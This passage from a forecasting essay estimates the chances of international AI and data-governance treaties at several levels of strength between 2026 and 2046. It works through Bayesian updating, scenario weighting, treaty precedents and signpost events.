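A forecaster applies new evidence to the odds of an estimate, as in the earlier example of new international bodies. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting estimate is 40% and the US then refuses to join any AI treaty talks before 2030. The forecaster thinks this refusal is half as likely if a regime is coming as if it is not.

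1. An estimate of 40% means odds of 40 to 60.
2. Halving the first number gives 20 to 60.
3. Converting back gives 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%.

The method goes wrong when a forecaster counts the same evidence twice. If the US also votes against a UN text on AI, halving the odds again would give 10 to 60, or 14%. But the refusal and the vote may both come from the same hostility to global rules. If so, the refusal already made the vote likely, and the vote should barely change the estimate.

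A Bayesian network can track such overlaps. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities. Arrows from "hostility to global rules" to both the refusal and the vote would prevent the double count. But someone has to supply every probability, and with 13 precedents most would be guesses.

The best recent test of these networks in geopolitics used far more data. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) used 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the US government funded. The networks used a person's forecast, its distance from the crowd's forecast, the time left and the person's record to estimate whether an event would happen.

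Martin compared the networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and with a weighted average of the crowd's forecasts. Martin scored each method by how often it gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. The crowd average scored 98.5%, the best network about 94%, and the best regression about 84%. Networks that learned how the inputs depended on one another did no better than networks that treated them as independent. Martin suggests that the crowd average already contained most of the useful information, and that sorting the numbers into a few broad bands lost some of it.

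These networks modelled forecasters, not the causes of events, and the questions closed within about 18 months. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a network modelling crises, rivalry and treaties would help forecast 2046. Its winning method pushed the crowd's average away from 50%, turning 70% into 78% and 30% into 22%, because crowds in such tournaments tend to be too cautious. That method is hard to apply to 2046 because nobody has shown that crowds are also too cautious about events twenty years away.

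### A crisis world and a calm world

Another approach is to estimate the chance separately for different kinds of future and then combine the results. Again with illustrative figures, suppose there is a 30% chance of a world with a serious international crisis over data or AI, in which a regime has a 60% chance. In the remaining 70%, the world stays calm and a regime has a 15% chance. The overall chance is

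0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.18 + 0.105 = 28.5%.

The calculation shows which disagreements matter. If a forecaster puts the chance of a crisis at 50% but accepts the other estimates, the total rises to 37.5%. It falls to 19.5% if the only change is to give a regime a 30% chance of emerging if a crisis occurs.

A crisis may help less than 60% implies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, finds that outside shocks are a leading factor in the deaths of international organisations. The rules that follow a crisis may also be weak. Governments adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025, five years after Covid-19 spread around the world, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most tools for monitoring countries' preparations have been voluntary or based on self-reporting. A crisis should therefore raise the estimate for level 3 more than the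 one for level 5.

### Estimates for levels 3, 4 and 5

The estimates below are judgements based on these calculations, and the inputs are illustrative. They cover December 2026 to December 2046.

| Outcome | Range | Central estimate | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, counting the UN cybercrime treaty | 80–95% | 90% | Signatories ratify roughly as they did earlier UN crime treaties |
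| Level 3, without it | 50–80% | 65% | Willing states go ahead without the great powers |
| Level 4 | 6–25% | 15% | The US becomes willing to ratify a treaty that includes China |
| Level 5 | 1–6% | 3% | The great powers accept inspection or penalties |

**Level 3** is much likelier than the precedents alone suggest, because it needs only 20 states and most major powers can stay out. Without the cybercrime treaty, there are at least four routes to it, with these illustrative chances:

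- The Council of Europe's AI treaty gains 19 parties besides the EU (35%).
- A trade agreement with duties on data protection, such as the reduced WTO text, takes effect (30%).
- A group of states bans or restricts autonomous weapons (25%).
- Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization accept duties on how they govern AI (15%).

If the four routes were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 29%, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be 71%. But a general loss of interest in treaties would hurt all four, so 65% is a better estimate.

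The route through autonomous weapons has a close precedent in the treaty on cluster bombs. In November 2006, talks on cluster bombs failed in a forum that required consensus. A group of states then negotiated outside that forum and finished a treaty in 2008, which came into force in 2010. According to Kravik, the states that hold around 90% of the world's cluster bombs took no part. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would satisfy level 3 while leaving out most of the countries that build them.

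One way to estimate the probability of **Level 4** is to return to the 13 cases and require every leading power to join. The wait then grows to 22 years for the telegraph because Britain joined late, 46 for nuclear weapons because China did, and 60 for aviation because the Soviet Union did. Only three of the 12 older cases, or 25%, would have met that standard within twenty years. Halving the yearly rate to allow for the slowdown gives 13%. This adjustment seems more justified here because the great powers caused much of the slowdown.

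The other way is to multiply the estimate for level 3 by the chance that all three powers then join. Since 2000, states have adopted about a dozen UN treaties, not counting protocols to earlier ones, that are now in force, are open to every country and regulate conduct on a contested subject. The US, China and the EU or its members have all joined four of them, or about one in three. Those four cover organised crime, corruption, nuclear terrorism and mercury, and the newest dates from 2013. One in three therefore looks too high for today, and one in five may be fairer. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.20 gives 13% again. Both methods depend on a chosen discount, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

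The US could also join the cybercrime treaty, and that possibility raises the central estimate to about 15%. Metaculus forecasters give higher probabilities for a US–China AI treaty, which is a reason to keep the top of the range at 25%, though their figures include bilateral treaties.

**Level 5** requires the three powers to accept a body with legal power over them. None of the four recent treaties that they all joined has one. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, but it took effect in 1997, after the Cold War. If a level 4 treaty has a one-in-five chance of including such powers, the probability of level 5 is 3%. The most likely form may be a trade agreement whose tribunal can authorise penalties, since the US and China have both accepted that principle before. Inspecting AI data centres would require a much larger change in their relations.

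### Events that should change the estimates

Each ratio in this table shows how many times as likely the event is in a future that reaches the level as in one that does not. These ratios are also illustrative. Each change starts from the central estimate, with the cybercrime treaty left out of level 3.

| Date | Event | Level | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The US–China trade truce lapses and tariffs rise | 4 | 0.85 | 15% to 13% |
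| May 2027 | The UN's AI dialogue meets as planned | 3 and 4 | About 1 | None |
| By September 2027 | The UN working group agrees on principles for cross-border data flows | 4 | 1.2 | 15% to 17% |
| From September 2027 | All three powers make a specific commitment at the Global Digital Compact's review | 4 | 2 | 15% to 26% |
| From September 2027 | One of the three rejects the review's text | 4 | 0.8 | 15% to 12% |
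| End of 2028 | The Council of Europe's AI treaty is in force | 3 | 1.3 | 65% to 71% |
| End of 2030 | The same treaty is still not in force | 3 | 0.7 | 65% to 57% |
| By the end of 2030 | Willing states open treaty talks on autonomous weapons outside the consensus forum | 3 | 2 | 65% to 79% |
| After January 2029 | A new US president asks the Senate to approve a data or AI treaty that China has joined | 4 | 3 | 15% to 35% |

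A forecaster should not simply multiply all the ratios together, since a better relationship between Washington and Beijing could produce several of these events at once. If the cybercrime treaty still has fewer than ten ratifications at the end of 2029, the 90% estimate should fall to about 80%.

The estimates should also fall as time passes without a qualifying treaty. If no treaty has reached level 3 by December 2036, and the yearly chance has stayed the same, the estimate for the remaining ten years should be 41% instead of 65%. For level 4, it should be 8% instead of 15%.
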